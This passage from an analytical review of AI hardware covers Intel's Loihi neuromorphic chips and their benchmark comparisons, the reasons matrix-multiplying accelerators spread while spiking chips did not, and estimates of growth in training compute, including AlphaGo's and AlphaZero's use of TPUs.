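Here *x<sub>1</sub>* and *y<sub>1</sub>* are the fast traces of the sender and the receiver. The variable *x<sub>0</sub>* is 1 if the sender pulses in the current step and 0 otherwise, and *y<sub>0</sub>* is the same for the receiver. Suppose the weight is 50, both traces start at 0, each pulse adds 100 to its neuron's trace, and the engine applies the rule at every step.

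| Time step | Event | Trace on the other side | Change | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | sender pulses | receiver's trace is 0 | 0 | 50 |
| 20 | receiver pulses | sender's trace has faded from 100 to 61 | 61/16 ≈ +4 | 54 |
| 25 | sender pulses again | receiver's trace has faded from 100 to 78 | −78/16 ≈ −5 | 49 |

Users can write many other rules, as long as they have the form

$$w' = w + \sum_i S_i \prod_j (V_{ij} + C_{ij})$$

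Each *V* is a quantity available at the synapse, such as a trace, a pulse or the weight, and each *S* and *C* is a constant that the user chooses. The rule above has two products, with *S* equal to 1/16 and −1/16 and every *C* equal to 0. If a rule uses the slow traces instead, the weight depends on how often the two neurons have pulsed recently and very little on the exact order of their pulses.

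A synapse can also store a tag, an extra number that helps when feedback comes late. A rule could write the +4 from step 20 into the tag without changing the weight. If a reward signal arrives 50 steps later, a second rule adds the tag to the weight; otherwise, the weight stays the same.

Backpropagation sends the error back through the whole network, so the correction for a weight in the first layer takes account of all the layers after it. On Loihi, each synapse is adjusted using only information from the two neurons it connects, plus any reward signal. The chip can therefore learn from each example as it arrives, without storing the outputs of every layer for a backward pass. But this information is not enough to calculate whether a larger weight would reduce the network's error, which matters more for synapses further from the output layer.

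For this reason, researchers trained Loihi's deep networks on conventional computers too. *Advancing Neuromorphic Computing With Loihi* (Davies, Wild and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the chip's first three years, describes a network for recognising hand gestures. Researchers trained it elsewhere and then let Loihi adjust only the last layer, which was enough to learn new gestures on the spot. In another experiment, the controller of a robot arm adapted when the arm picked up something heavy. TrueNorth had neither of these useful abilities. But Mayberry's claim that Loihi "does not need to be trained in the traditional way" was not true for deep networks. Davies and colleagues wrote that real-time learning from labelled examples in such networks was still very far off on any hardware.

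### Sparse coding

Intel's first published test on Loihi had nothing to do with learning. In January 2018 its engineers described the chip in the journal IEEE Micro and used it for sparse coding, which means describing a picture as a combination of as few standard patterns as possible. In mathematical terms, this is a LASSO problem. If *x* is the picture, *d<sub>i</sub>* are the patterns and *a<sub>i</sub>* their strengths, which cannot be negative here, the task is to find the strengths that minimise

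$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Big\lVert x-\sum_i a_i d_i\Big\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i a_i$$

The first part measures how badly the combination matches the picture. The second adds a penalty, weighted by λ, for using patterns, so the best solution leaves most of them out.

On Loihi each pattern has its own neuron, whose pulse rate represents the pattern's strength. Neurons with similar patterns inhibit each other. Suppose λ is 0.2, the picture is identical to pattern A, and pattern B has an overlap of 0.8 with A, where 1 means identical. Neuron A receives an input of 1, subtracts λ and settles at 0.8. Neuron B receives 0.8, but A inhibits it by 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The remaining 0.16 is less than λ, so B is silent and the network reaches the correct solution, which uses A alone. With thousands of patterns, all the neurons compete this way at once, and soon only a few are still active.

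According to the 2018 paper, Loihi's energy-delay product, the energy used multiplied by the time taken, was more than 1,000 times better than that of conventional solvers on a CPU, compared at the same manufacturing process, voltage and chip area. A chip that is 50 times as fast and uses a twentieth of the energy would improve the product 1,000 times, so this result does not mean a thousandfold saving in energy.

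Davies and colleagues later repeated the comparison with larger problems. The baseline was FISTA, the leading conventional algorithm, running on an Intel Core i7-4790, a desktop processor from 2014. With a few hundred unknowns, Loihi did 10 to 100 times better. With about 100,000 unknowns, it was up to 100,000 times as fast and used as little as a millionth of the energy. These figures imply that Loihi drew about a tenth of the CPU's power, so nearly all of the energy saving came from finishing sooner.

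The comparison stopped once the solution was within about 1% of the best possible value, which is roughly as close as Loihi gets. FISTA can get much closer given more time. The survey also leaves out GPUs, which would have solved such a parallel problem faster than a single desktop CPU. Even so, a chip would have to be enormously faster than that CPU to match Loihi on the largest problems.

### Where the gains were

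By 2021 more than 100 research groups were using Loihi. Davies and colleagues collected the groups' comparisons of Loihi with conventional hardware. The table shows some of the best results.

| Task | Compared with | Loihi's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Filling a 20 × 20 grid so that no number repeats in a row or column | CPU | 44 times as fast, 2,790 times less energy |
| Finding shortest paths in networks of up to a million points | CPU | more than 100 times as fast, except in the smallest networks |
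| Tracking a robot's heading while mapping its surroundings | CPU | 100 times less power |
| Controlling a robot arm | CPU | 4.6 times less power at similar speed |
| Controlling a robot arm | GPU | 43 times less power, shorter response time |
| Recognising digits with a recurrent network, one at a time | GPU | energy-delay product 60,000 times lower |
| The same, with the GPU working on batches | GPU | energy-delay product 37 times lower |

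Most of these networks contain feedback loops, and only a few of their neurons are active at a time. In the path search, for example, every point is a neuron and every connection has a delay equal to its length. Pulses spread from the destination in all directions, and the first to reach the starting point has taken the shortest route. Loihi follows all the routes at once and uses energy only where pulses are moving.

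Some of the baselines were weak. The CPU ran its path search in Python, a programming language that often takes ten or more times as long as compiled code to do calculations, so part of the hundredfold advantage may be due to the language. Preparing a network of a million points for Loihi could also take hours, which is worthwhile only if the same network will be searched many times. Loihi handles one input at a time, and the last two rows of the table show that most of its advantage disappeared when the GPU processed inputs in batches.

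Standard feed-forward networks, in which data pass from layer to layer without loops, gained little from Loihi. Small ones used up to 100 times less energy than on conventional chips and took about as long, but large ones were much slower. These networks work with finely graded numbers, which Loihi had to express as pulse rates. Telling 256 values apart by counting pulses takes 255 time steps, and every additional bit doubles the time. Each additional layer also requires more steps. Networks that filled several chips were slowed further by congestion, because the links between chips had only about a thirtieth of the bandwidth of those inside a chip.

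The simpler arithmetic did not help either. One addition in a spiking neuron on Loihi takes more energy than a multiply-accumulate on a typical AI accelerator, because Loihi has to look up where to send each pulse. An accelerator avoids this lookup by processing data in a fixed order. Davies and colleagues called it naïve to expect spiking networks to beat accelerators at the task for which engineers had optimised those chips.

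They also saw cost as an obstacle, because Loihi stores everything in on-chip memory, which costs about 100 times as much per bit as DRAM. They therefore expected the first commercial uses to be small, in sensors and robots. All the authors worked for Intel, so their conclusions about the chip's weaknesses are more persuasive than their long list of successes.

### Two machines for simulating brains

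In 2016 the European Union's Human Brain Project opened two other neuromorphic machines to researchers, SpiNNaker in Manchester and BrainScaleS in Heidelberg. Both are used mainly to simulate brain tissue. SpiNNaker simulates neurons in software on small general-purpose processors, 18 to a chip, usually at the speed of real nerve cells. Only the network that delivers the pulses is specialised, so a researcher can try a new kind of neuron by writing a new program. BrainScaleS uses analogue circuits on a whole silicon wafer. Their voltages follow equations similar to those of nerve cells but change about 10,000 times as fast, so the machine can simulate a day of brain activity in about nine seconds. This helps researchers study slow processes such as learning, but no two analogue circuits behave exactly alike, and nobody can change their equations once the wafer is finished. According to Davies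 and colleagues, it has been hard to show that either machine is useful to neuroscientists. They cite a 2018 study in which ordinary GPUs simulated a piece of cortex faster and with less energy.

### Loihi 2 and Hala Point

Intel introduced Loihi 2, which has up to a million neurons and 120 million synapses, in September 2021. Wheeler (2021), in *Loihi 2 Advances Spiking R&D*, notes that Intel moved to a much finer manufacturing process but did not use it to add far more transistors. The larger change was in what the neurons can do. According to *Contemporary implementations of spiking bio-inspired neural networks* (2024), Loihi had one basic neuron model, whereas users of Loihi 2 can program their own. Loihi 2's pulses can also carry a number of up to 32 bits.

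These graded pulses remove the worst problem of running feed-forward networks on the first chip. A neuron can now send the value 200 in one message instead of 200 pulses. The receiving neuron now has to multiply, as in a conventional network, but it still does nothing when no message arrives. Other neuromorphic designs have also moved closer to conventional networks. IBM gave up spikes altogether in NorthPole. SpiNNaker2, the successor to the Manchester machine, has 152 processors per chip and adds circuits for ordinary matrix multiplication.

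In 2024 Intel delivered Hala Point, a system of 1,152 Loihi 2 chips, to Sandia National Laboratories in the United States. It has 1.15 billion neurons and up to 128 billion synapses, or up to about 110 synapses per neuron. Nerve cells in the human brain have thousands. In August 2025 Zhejiang University in China presented Darwin Monkey, a system with about 2 billion neurons.

### Language models on neuromorphic chips

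*AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, argues that neuromorphic chips should in principle suit language models, because only some of the neurons in a large model matter for any one token. But a transformer uses all earlier tokens to produce each new one, so it has to store a growing amount of data and reread it each time. Loihi 2, by contrast, works best when each neuron needs only its own state.

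*Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* (2025) therefore uses a different kind of model, which carries forward a summary of fixed size from token to token. Its weights are limited to −1, 0 and 1, like those of IBM's networks on TrueNorth, so it needs hardly any multiplication. In preliminary tests, a model with 370 million weights generated text up to three times as fast as transformers on a small GPU, with half the energy. But the model was small, as GPT-3 had 470 times as many weights in 2020. The comparison also changed both the chip and the model, and the same model might have run faster than a transformer on the GPU too.

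As of December 2026, no developer of a leading AI model has reported training it on neuromorphic hardware. Hala Point would be too small for the job, since its 128 billion synapses could not hold even GPT-3's 175 billion weights. Researchers building spiking language models also train them on GPUs. The Chinese Academy of Sciences trained SpikingBrain this way in 2025, and the larger version has 76 billion weights.

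### Sensors, robots and the energy argument

Supporters of neuromorphic chips can reply that large language models are the wrong test. In *Компьютер, который умеет молчать. Зачем нужны нейроморфные чипы*, a Russian overview, Antipov (2026) expects drones, cameras and sensors to be the main proving ground, because a spiking chip can stay almost idle until something important happens. Companies already sell such chips. Electronic Design's *Is Neuromorphic Computing the Way for AI?* (2026) covers the Dutch firm Innatera's microcontrollers, which use spiking neurons to process sensor data. The Australian firm BrainChip is promoting its Akida chips for spacecraft. In *Heterogeneous Computing in Space*, Tapson (2026) points out that power, weight and radio capacity are all limited there. Tapson works for BrainChip, but the reasoning is sound, since a satellite that can recognise clouds does not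 have to transmit pictures of them.

Medical sensors are another possible use for spiking chips. Neuroscience News' *Neuromorphic Chip Decodes Brain's Emotion Waves* (2026) describes a spiking design that infers emotions from brain waves recorded on the scalp. It takes 18 microseconds and uses a fortieth of the energy that standard neural networks do. The speed has little practical value because brain waves take tens of milliseconds or longer to rise and fall, but the energy saving could matter in a device that runs all day on a small battery.

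The argument for using spiking chips in robots is partly about total electricity demand. 魏 (2026), in *WRC2026*, quotes Alois Knoll of the Technical University of Munich, who asked at a robot conference in August whether the world could supply the electricity for 1 to 10 billion humanoid robots with today's kind of computing. If each robot's computer drew 100 watts continuously, 10 billion of them would use 1,000 gigawatts, more than a quarter of the world's present electricity consumption. The number of robots is speculative, and their motors would also need power, which a more efficient chip would not reduce. Battery life is a more immediate reason to use spiking chips in robots, and here the results with the robot arm are encouraging.

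These arguments mostly lack a comparison with small conventional accelerators, like the neural engines in phones. Nearly all of the survey's baselines were CPUs and GPUs, but a company designing a drone or a hearing aid can also choose one of these accelerators, which are cheap, run standard networks and have improved greatly since 2017. A fortyfold advantage over a standard network on a general-purpose processor could shrink to very little against such a chip, just as the first TPU's advantage shrank when Nvidia's P40 replaced the K80 in the comparison.

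*Intel targets silicon photonics, in-memory computing beyond GPUs* (Liang, 2026) reported in November that Intel's technology roadmap still included neuromorphic computing. In December Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said he wanted to spend the next 10 to 15 years on a new architecture that would be neither a CPU nor a GPU and might be neuromorphic. *Intel's Tan looks past CPUs and GPUs* (Peddie, 2026) reported that Tan's benchmark is the brain's power use, 20 watts. A rack of AI hardware draws thousands of times as much, though the comparison somewhat favors the brain because a rack can serve many users at once. On Tan's schedule, the new architecture would be ready between 2036 and 2041, about two decades after Intel announced Loihi.

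## What the cases have in common and where they differ

| Chip | Purpose | Number format | Where the weights are | Flexibility | Who paid | Who used it | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First TPU | inference | 8-bit integers | DRAM on the card | most network types | Google | Google's own services | Google has reached the eighth generation |
| Nvidia V100 | training and inference | 16-bit floating point, 32-bit totals | high-bandwidth memory | any CUDA program | Nvidia, from sales to several markets | cloud companies, researchers, US government | successors lead the market |
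| TPU v2 | training and inference | bfloat16, 32-bit totals | high-bandwidth memory | most network types | Google | Google and cloud customers | later TPUs keep its basic design |
| Intel Lake Crest | training | Flexpoint | high-bandwidth memory | most network types | investors, then Intel | a few software developers | abandoned |
| Microsoft Brainwave | inference | 8-bit floating point | on the FPGA | software can rewire the circuits | Microsoft | Bing and Azure | GPUs and Maia chips run the large models |
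| Huawei and Apple phone units | inference | 16-bit floating point (Huawei) | the phone's main memory | small standard networks | the phone makers | phone owners | standard in new phones |
| Graphcore IPU | training and inference | 16-bit floating point | on the chip | every core can run its own program | investors | few customers | Graphcore belongs to SoftBank |
| IBM TrueNorth | inference | one-bit pulses, four strengths per neuron | on the chip | spiking networks, one neuron type | IBM and US defence agencies | research laboratories | its successor has no spiking neurons |
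| Intel Loihi | inference and local learning | pulses, weights of up to 9 bits | on the chip | programmable learning rules | Intel | more than 100 research groups | Loihi 2 is still a research chip |

### Similar engineering, different buyers

Every chip in the table represents numbers with fewer bits than the 32-bit floating point that was standard at the time. How far designers could reduce the number of bits depended on how much trouble the format caused programmers. Nervana's engineers gave up Flexpoint because it was too much trouble for them, and Google found that it had gone slightly too far with its first TPU. *Ten Lessons From Three Generations Shaped Google’s TPUv4i* (Patterson, 2021) includes the lesson that some inference needs floating point.

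Most of the designers also moved memory closer to the arithmetic, either by stacking DRAM beside the processor or by keeping all the weights on the chip. On-chip memory has since fallen further behind stacked DRAM in capacity. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) reports that the on-chip working memory of Google's training chips grew fourfold in eight years, from 32 to 128 megabytes, while their stacked DRAM grew twelvefold, from 16 to 192 gigabytes. Language models grew faster than either, so chips that relied on on-chip memory ran out of space first.

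Simpler control also saved energy. In *TPU v4*, Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues (2023) compare Google's 2020 chip of the same name with Nvidia's A100. The A100 switches between many threads and needs 27 megabytes of registers, the small stores next to the arithmetic circuits, while TPU v4 needs a quarter of a megabyte. Each number that enters one of the TPU's arrays is used in 128 multiplications, compared with 4 in the A100's matrix units. Jouppi and colleagues think these differences help explain why the A100 drew 1.3 to 1.9 times as much power, although they did not measure each cause separately. Loihi is the exception, since it has to look up a destination for every pulse.

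The successes differed from the failures in their buyers, not in these features, which Lake Crest and Graphcore's IPU also had. Google, Microsoft and the phone makers knew which networks they wanted to run and owned the products that used them. Nvidia could not know which networks its buyers would run, but it already had customers for the rest of the GPU. Nervana and Graphcore had to guess what prospective customers would want. The designers of spiking chips knew even less about what their chips would be used for, and in the 2019 interview *Building brain-inspired computing* one neuromorphic researcher advised giving up on general-purpose machines and building for a single application, such as processing sensor data.

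The companies also had different reasons for building chips, so their success can't all be judged by the same test. Google wanted to limit the cost of serving its users, and it could judge the TPU by its own bills. Microsoft cared most about response time, and Apple and Huawei about battery life. TrueNorth never competed with GPUs, but it met DARPA's target of a million neurons and gave researchers a tool for studying brain-like computing, which was part of what DARPA had paid for.

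Nvidia and Intel had markets to defend. Jouppi and colleagues write in their 2026 paper that Google's announcement of the TPU spurred Intel to buy Nervana and Movidius, a maker of vision chips, within four months, and investors to put $1.5 billion into 45 start-ups within 18 months. The timing fits, but Nervana was already designing its chip and Nvidia had been working on the V100 for years. Google's example probably did more to attract investment than to inspire new ideas.

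### Why matrix chips spread and spiking chips did not

The simplest explanation for the success of matrix-multiplying chips is that they ran networks that already worked. Google designed its first TPU for services that people used every day, whereas IBM finished TrueNorth before anyone had shown that spiking networks could match conventional ones on standard tests. IBM later dropped spikes, which supports this explanation. But the explanation does not account for NorthPole, which runs conventional networks and is still not on general sale, or for Nervana and Graphcore, which failed with chips for proven networks. Nor does it fully account for Loihi, which did very well at sparse coding and path search. These methods are useful, but far fewer customers need them than need image recognition or translation.

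Spiking chips can now do well on some ordinary tasks too. TechTarget describes a 2025 test in which a neuromorphic chip classified images using 99.5% less energy and 76.7% less time than Nvidia's GTX 1080. That graphics card came out in 2016 and has no tensor cores, so the result is weak evidence of how the chip would compare with a current accelerator.

A second explanation is software. According to Jouppi and colleagues, Google's six test networks took only 100 to 1,500 lines of code each, and TensorFlow could run them on either a GPU or a TPU. *What is Cognitive Computing?* (2023) notes that TrueNorth had its own programming language, Corelet. *Bridging Brains and Machines* (2025) says that even simple applications on neuromorphic chips used to require specialists, and that Lava, an open-source framework meant to make this easier, is still maturing. The survey of available tools in *The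 Promise of Spiking Neural Networks for Ubiquitous Computing* (2025) lists three programs for simulating spiking networks, BindsNET, Brian2 and NEST, as having no support for neuromorphic hardware.

Poor software, however, is partly a result of having few users. Google wrote new software when it had a chip worth using, and its programmers have since moved from TensorFlow to a newer system, JAX. Graphcore supported the most popular frameworks and still found few buyers. Software explains more about which matrix-multiplying chips spread. Hugging Face's *ai hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed*, an audit of the 4,000 most-downloaded open models in May 2026, found that many leading developers had trained on Nvidia chips but few besides Google had used TPUs. Both kinds of chip run the same networks, so the algorithms cannot explain the difference. Google's long refusal to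 sell TPUs, rather than software, must explain some of it.

The third explanation, that spiking chips had no equally good training method, was stronger in 2014 than it is now. Esser and colleagues trained networks for TrueNorth with invented slopes in 2016, and *The road to commercial success for neuromorphic technologies* (Muir and Sheik, 2025) calls such training an off-the-shelf technique. But *Roadmap to Neuromorphic Computing with Emerging Technologies* (2024) calls the lack of suitable training methods a crucial bottleneck, because training with invented slopes takes a lot of computation and the finished network may need 100 time steps to give an answer. Both assessments can be right if the method works but is inefficient.

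Developers train spiking networks mostly on GPUs. *NeuroTrain* (2026) explains that spiking chips are built for separate units that exchange little information, which makes it hard to run backpropagation on them. Learning rules like Loihi's suit the hardware much better but do not train deep networks as well. Developers of spiking chips therefore have to choose between a competitor's chips, which train networks better, and their own.

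Sales stayed small even after a usable training method existed, which suggests that training was not the main obstacle. *In-Sensor-Memory Computing for Post-Von Neumann Intelligence* cites the market researcher Yole Group's estimate that the market for neuromorphic sensing and computing was worth $28 million in 2024. Nvidia's data-centre business took in about that much every two hours. Yole expects the market to reach $822 million by 2029, and optimists such as Dhireesha Kudithipudi of the University of Texas, quoted in eeNews Europe's *review looks at roadmap for neuromorphic computing at scale*, see an "AlexNet-like moment". But AlexNet had beaten every rival at a task that much of its field was working on, and neither TrueNorth nor Loihi has done that. Of the three explanations for why spiking chips stayed rare, the best is the lack of a proven, widely needed algorithm.

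### The hardware lottery

In her 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery*, Sara Hooker, then at Google, argued that an idea may succeed because it suits existing hardware and software, rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Her main example is the long neglect of deep networks when researchers relied on CPUs. In 2012 Google researchers used 16,000 CPU cores for a network that recognised cats, and a year later another group did the same with two CPU cores and four GPUs. Programming languages can have a similar effect. LISP and Prolog, which AI researchers favoured until the mid-1990s, suited logical rules but were awkward for neural networks.

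Hooker expected dedicated chips to make unusual ideas even harder to pursue. A new chip takes two to three years and $30 to $80 million to develop, and it pays off only if people use it for more than three years, so designers choose operations that are already common in commercial products. Her example is capsule networks, an alternative to convolutional networks in which groups of neurons represent the parts of an object and how they fit together. They ran reasonably well on CPUs but very slowly on GPUs and TPUs. This shows that unusual ideas are harder to test, but not that capsule networks would have succeeded on other hardware, and Hooker acknowledges that such questions are hard to answer.

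Deep learning already worked for reading zip codes, recognising speech and classifying images before TPUs and tensor cores existed, so dedicated chips cannot be the reason it prevailed over other approaches. GPUs may still be the reason, since their designers had video games in mind, and Hooker calls their usefulness for neural networks a fluke.

Transformers are a better test, because they spread after the new chips had arrived. Unlike recurrent networks, they process all the words of a text at once during training, so they can use far more arithmetic units at the same time. *Benchmarking TPU, GPU, and CPU Platforms for Deep Learning* (2019) found that recurrent networks used less than 26% of a TPU's peak speed and less than 9% of a GPU's. To compete with transformers, recurrent networks would have had to learn much more from each operation. Suitability for the hardware clearly mattered,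 as Hooker would expect, but "lottery" is a misleading word for it. Since the end of Dennard scaling, designers have made chips faster mainly by adding parallel units, so a network that can use these has an advantage on almost any fast machine.

Researchers still disagree about whether today's chips narrow the field. In a post on Computer Architecture Today, Amir Yazdanbakhsh and Jan Wassenberg of Google DeepMind describe a feedback loop in which researchers rewrite their problems as matrix multiplications because chips and compilers handle these well, the resulting methods dominate, and companies build more chips for them. They also present the opposite view, that deep learning "won fair and square" by improving with more computing power, and that everyone benefits when the whole field improves one kind of machine. They would prefer to make successful accelerators more general, as Nvidia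 did when it opened its graphics chips to other programs. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) points out that researchers can also influence hardware, since writing algorithms for chips that are not yet common helps create a market for those chips.

*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips optimised for transformers could hold back text diffusion, which refines a whole passage in several rounds instead of writing one token at a time. The example is unconvincing because text diffusion models usually consist of transformer layers themselves, and they use each weight for many tokens at once, which suits a chip with more arithmetic than memory bandwidth. Spiking networks fit the argument better. *Solving Sparse Finite Element Problems on Neuromorphic Hardware* (2025) observes that deep networks have largely evolved to suit GPUs, so comparing chips on deep networks favours GPUs. The study instead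 programs a spiking system directly, without training, to solve the equations used in physical simulations.

Google's experience is the best evidence that matrix chips can stay useful as new ideas appear. According to Jouppi and colleagues, the block diagram of TPU v2 still describes every training TPU up to Ironwood, and these chips now run transformers and diffusion models. Sceptics had warned that TPUs would soon be out of date. However, this evidence covers only networks that people at Google chose to run when they already had TPUs, so it would leave out any idea that was too slow to try on one.

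### Designing for today's networks

A chip can also become outdated while its designers are still working on it. In their 2017 paper, Jouppi and colleagues suspected that chip designers had concentrated on convolutional networks because these were prominent in competitions, though they made up only 5% of the TPU's work. They hoped designers would put at least as much effort into MLPs and LSTMs. But the mix of networks running on TPUs soon changed again, according to figures in Jouppi and colleagues' 2023 paper.

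| Network type | July 2016 (inference) | April 2019 (both) | February 2020 (inference) | October 2022 (training) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLPs and recommendation models | 61% | 27% | 25% | 24% |
| Recurrent networks, including LSTMs | 29% | 21% | 29% | 2% |
| Convolutional networks | 5% | 24% | 18% | 12% |
| Transformers | 0% | 21% | 28% | 57% |

The columns cover different kinds of work, which explains some of the changes. Even so, a designer who followed the 2017 advice and built special circuits for LSTMs would have had little use for them five years later. By 2026 recurrent networks made up less than 0.5% of the training on Google's TPUs and transformers 74%. The designers Google had criticised were not entirely wrong, since convolutional networks had risen to 24% by 2019 and were probably more common in phones than in data centres.

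TPU v2 avoided this trap because most of its circuits served matrix multiplication, which all these networks need. Its one narrow bet was a set of small processors called SparseCores, which handled the scattered table lookups in recommendation models. In TPU v4 they made such models five to seven times as fast and took up only about 5% of the chip, so Google would have lost little if those models had disappeared. As transformers became dominant, Google also began using the SparseCores to coordinate the exchange of data between chips.

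Google's training work is now more concentrated on one type of network than its inference was in 2016, and chip designers have also specialized. *Lincoln AI Computing Survey (LAICS) and Trends* (2025) describes Nvidia's recent GPUs as "true transformer/generative AI accelerators", with larger matrix units and 4-bit and 6-bit formats. A successor to the transformer would probably run well on them if it still relied on large matrix multiplications, but one that consisted mainly of scattered memory lookups would leave most of their arithmetic units idle.

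## How much the new chips sped up AI

In May 2018 Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI published *AI and Compute*, which estimated how many operations it took to train each of 15 well-known AI systems. This total, called training compute, rose 300,000-fold from AlexNet, an image network of 2012, to AlphaGo Zero, a Go program of October 2017, doubling every 3.4 months. At the older pace of one doubling every two years, it would have risen about sixfold in the same time.

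### How OpenAI counted

Where a paper described a network in enough detail, Amodei and Hernandez counted the operations. AlexNet's training went through 1.2 million pictures 90 times. One forward pass takes 0.75 billion multiply-accumulates, or 1.5 billion operations, and the backward pass triples the total:

$$1.2\times10^{6}\times 90\times 0.75\times10^{9}\times 2\times 3\approx 4.9\times10^{17}\text{ operations}$$

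For other papers they multiplied the number of chips by peak speed, training time and the share of the peak that the chips probably reached, usually 33% for GPUs. AlexNet took five to six days on two GPUs with a peak of 1.58 TFLOPS, and a day has 86,400 seconds:

$$2\times 1.58\times10^{12}\times 5.5\times 86{,}400\times 0.33\approx 5.0\times10^{17}\text{ operations}$$

Training AlexNet took between 0.005 and 0.006 petaflop/s-days. A petaflop/s-day is a thousand trillion operations per second for one day, or about 8.6 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations. Training AlphaGo Zero took about 1,700 petaflop/s-days, 300,000 times as much. Amodei and Hernandez aimed to be right within a factor of two or three, which is small compared with a 300,000-fold increase.

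"AI and Compute", a 2018 OpenAI analysis, attributed only part of the growth in training compute to custom hardware, in which it included GPUs as well as TPUs. It attributed the growth mainly to researchers finding ways to use more chips at once and being willing to pay for them. From 2012 to 2014, most of the large results came from one to eight GPUs, each with a peak of 1 to 2 TFLOPS. From 2014 to 2016, they came from 10 to 100 GPUs, each with a peak of 5 to 10 TFLOPS. The number of chips had risen about tenfold and the speed of each about fivefold before TPUs and tensor cores played much part in training.

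### A slower trend

OpenAI's growth rate turned out to be too high. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) examined 123 systems and found that training compute had doubled about every 5.7 months since 2010, compared with about every 21 months before then. At the faster rate, training compute would have grown about 1,600-fold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero.

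Most of the gap comes from the choice of systems. Sevilla and colleagues distinguish ordinary models from a group of very large ones that began with AlphaGo in late 2015. Companies with big budgets trained these with 10 to 100 times the compute that was usual at the time. Within this group, compute doubled only about every 10 months. OpenAI drew its trend line from an ordinary model of 2012 to one of the very largest of 2017, and so counted the jump between the two groups as steady growth. The researcher Alex Lyzhov made the opposite mistake when he concluded that growth had stalled because GPT-3, the most expensive model of 2020, had needed only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero.

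The division into two groups is debatable. Sevilla and colleagues first sorted the models by intuition and justified the choice statistically afterwards, and they say other interpretations are possible. But the finding that OpenAI's rate was too high doesn't depend on this division. Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022), which used about ten times as many systems as OpenAI did, estimates that forecasts based on OpenAI's figure were too fast by roughly a factor of two.

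Sevilla and several of his coauthors later founded the research group Epoch AI, which keeps the data up to date. As of December 2026, Epoch AI estimates that training compute has grown 4.4 times a year since 2010, doubling every 5.6 months. It attributes most of this growth to higher spending and a smaller part to better hardware.

### What counts as training

AlphaGo Zero, the last point on OpenAI's line, affects the trend so much that Epoch AI left it and its predecessor, AlphaGo Master, out of one analysis in 2024. Among the ten largest models at any time, compute has grown by a factor of 4.2 a year since 2018 excluding these two, or 3.3 including them.

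The program is unusual because it produced its own training examples by playing millions of games against itself, a method called self-play. OpenAI's total of about 1,700 petaflop/s-days includes these games. Epoch AI's list gives 6.5 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations, or 7.5 petaflop/s-days. This is less than 1/200 of OpenAI's figure and only about 1,400 times AlexNet's total.

The lower figure apparently covers only the computation used to adjust the network's weights. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues report in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that AlphaGo Zero learned from 3.1 million batches of 2,048 positions, or 6.3 billion in total. A network of its size needs roughly 10<sup>11</sup> operations to learn from one position. Multiplying that by the number of positions gives almost exactly Epoch AI's figure.

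Both ways of counting are defensible. The weights could not have improved without the games, which is a reason to include the compute used to play them, but a language model's training compute does not include the work of the people who wrote its texts. The choice greatly affects how to judge the first TPU, which could not adjust weights but was very good at running the games.

### AlphaGo's TPUs

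AlphaGo chooses a move by searching through possible continuations. At each new position, neural networks estimate which moves are worth exploring and who is likely to win. Faster hardware therefore lets it examine more positions in the same time. When it beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015, it ran on 176 GPUs. For its match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in March 2016, the developers replaced the GPUs with 48 TPUs.

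| Version | Year | Hardware during play | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | 2015 | 176 GPUs | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 2016 | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | 2017 | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | 2017 | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |

The Elo rating measures playing strength, here with five seconds of thinking time per move. A player rated 200 points higher than an opponent should win about 75% of their games. The switch to TPUs cut AlphaGo's rated power from more than 40,000 watts to about 10,000, according to a chart from DeepMind (2017), the Google subsidiary that developed the program. The lower figure probably includes the host servers, since 48 TPUs fill 12 of the servers used in Google's tests, which were rated at 861 watts each, or about 10,300 watts in total.

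TPUs were only one reason for the 595-point improvement from AlphaGo Fan to AlphaGo Lee, which also had larger networks and more training. Later improvements owed far more to algorithms. AlphaGo Zero was rated 1,446 points above AlphaGo Lee with a twelfth as many TPUs, and beat it by 100 games to 0. When Silver and colleagues tested parts of the new design separately, a better type of convolutional network added more than 600 points and merging two networks into one added about 600 more, so each change added about as much as the entire gain from AlphaGo Fan to AlphaGo Lee.

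### Why self-play suited an inference chip

TPUs had a larger role in AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero that also learned chess and shogi (Japanese chess). AlphaZero used 5,000 first-generation TPUs to play the games and 64 second-generation TPUs to adjust the weights, according to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017). Training took 9 hours for chess, 12 for shogi and 34 for Go.

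The final version of the paper, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues), appeared in *Science* a year later. It gives the same 5,000 TPUs and the same times for chess and shogi, but it lists 16 second-generation TPUs instead of 64, and 13 days for Go. Both TPU counts may refer to the same hardware, since Google mounted four chips on each module and often called the whole module a TPU. The Go run, however, was clearly new. Each of its 700,000 training steps took about nine times as long as before, probably because AlphaZero played more games per step. AlphaZero also overtook AlphaGo Lee after 74,000 steps instead of 165,000. DeepMind (2018) also gives 13 days for Go on its website.

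There were so many more first-generation chips because self-play consists almost entirely of inference. AlphaZero ran 800 simulations before each move, and each simulation normally required one forward pass through the network. Learning from a position took about as much arithmetic as three forward passes. In chess, AlphaZero played 44 million games and learned from 700,000 batches of 4,096 positions, or 2.9 billion positions in total. At roughly 80 moves per game, counting both sides, the games contained about 3.5 billion positions, so the program used each position about once on average. The ratio of arithmetic for playing to arithmetic for learning was therefore at least 800 to 3, and inference made up more than 99% of the total.

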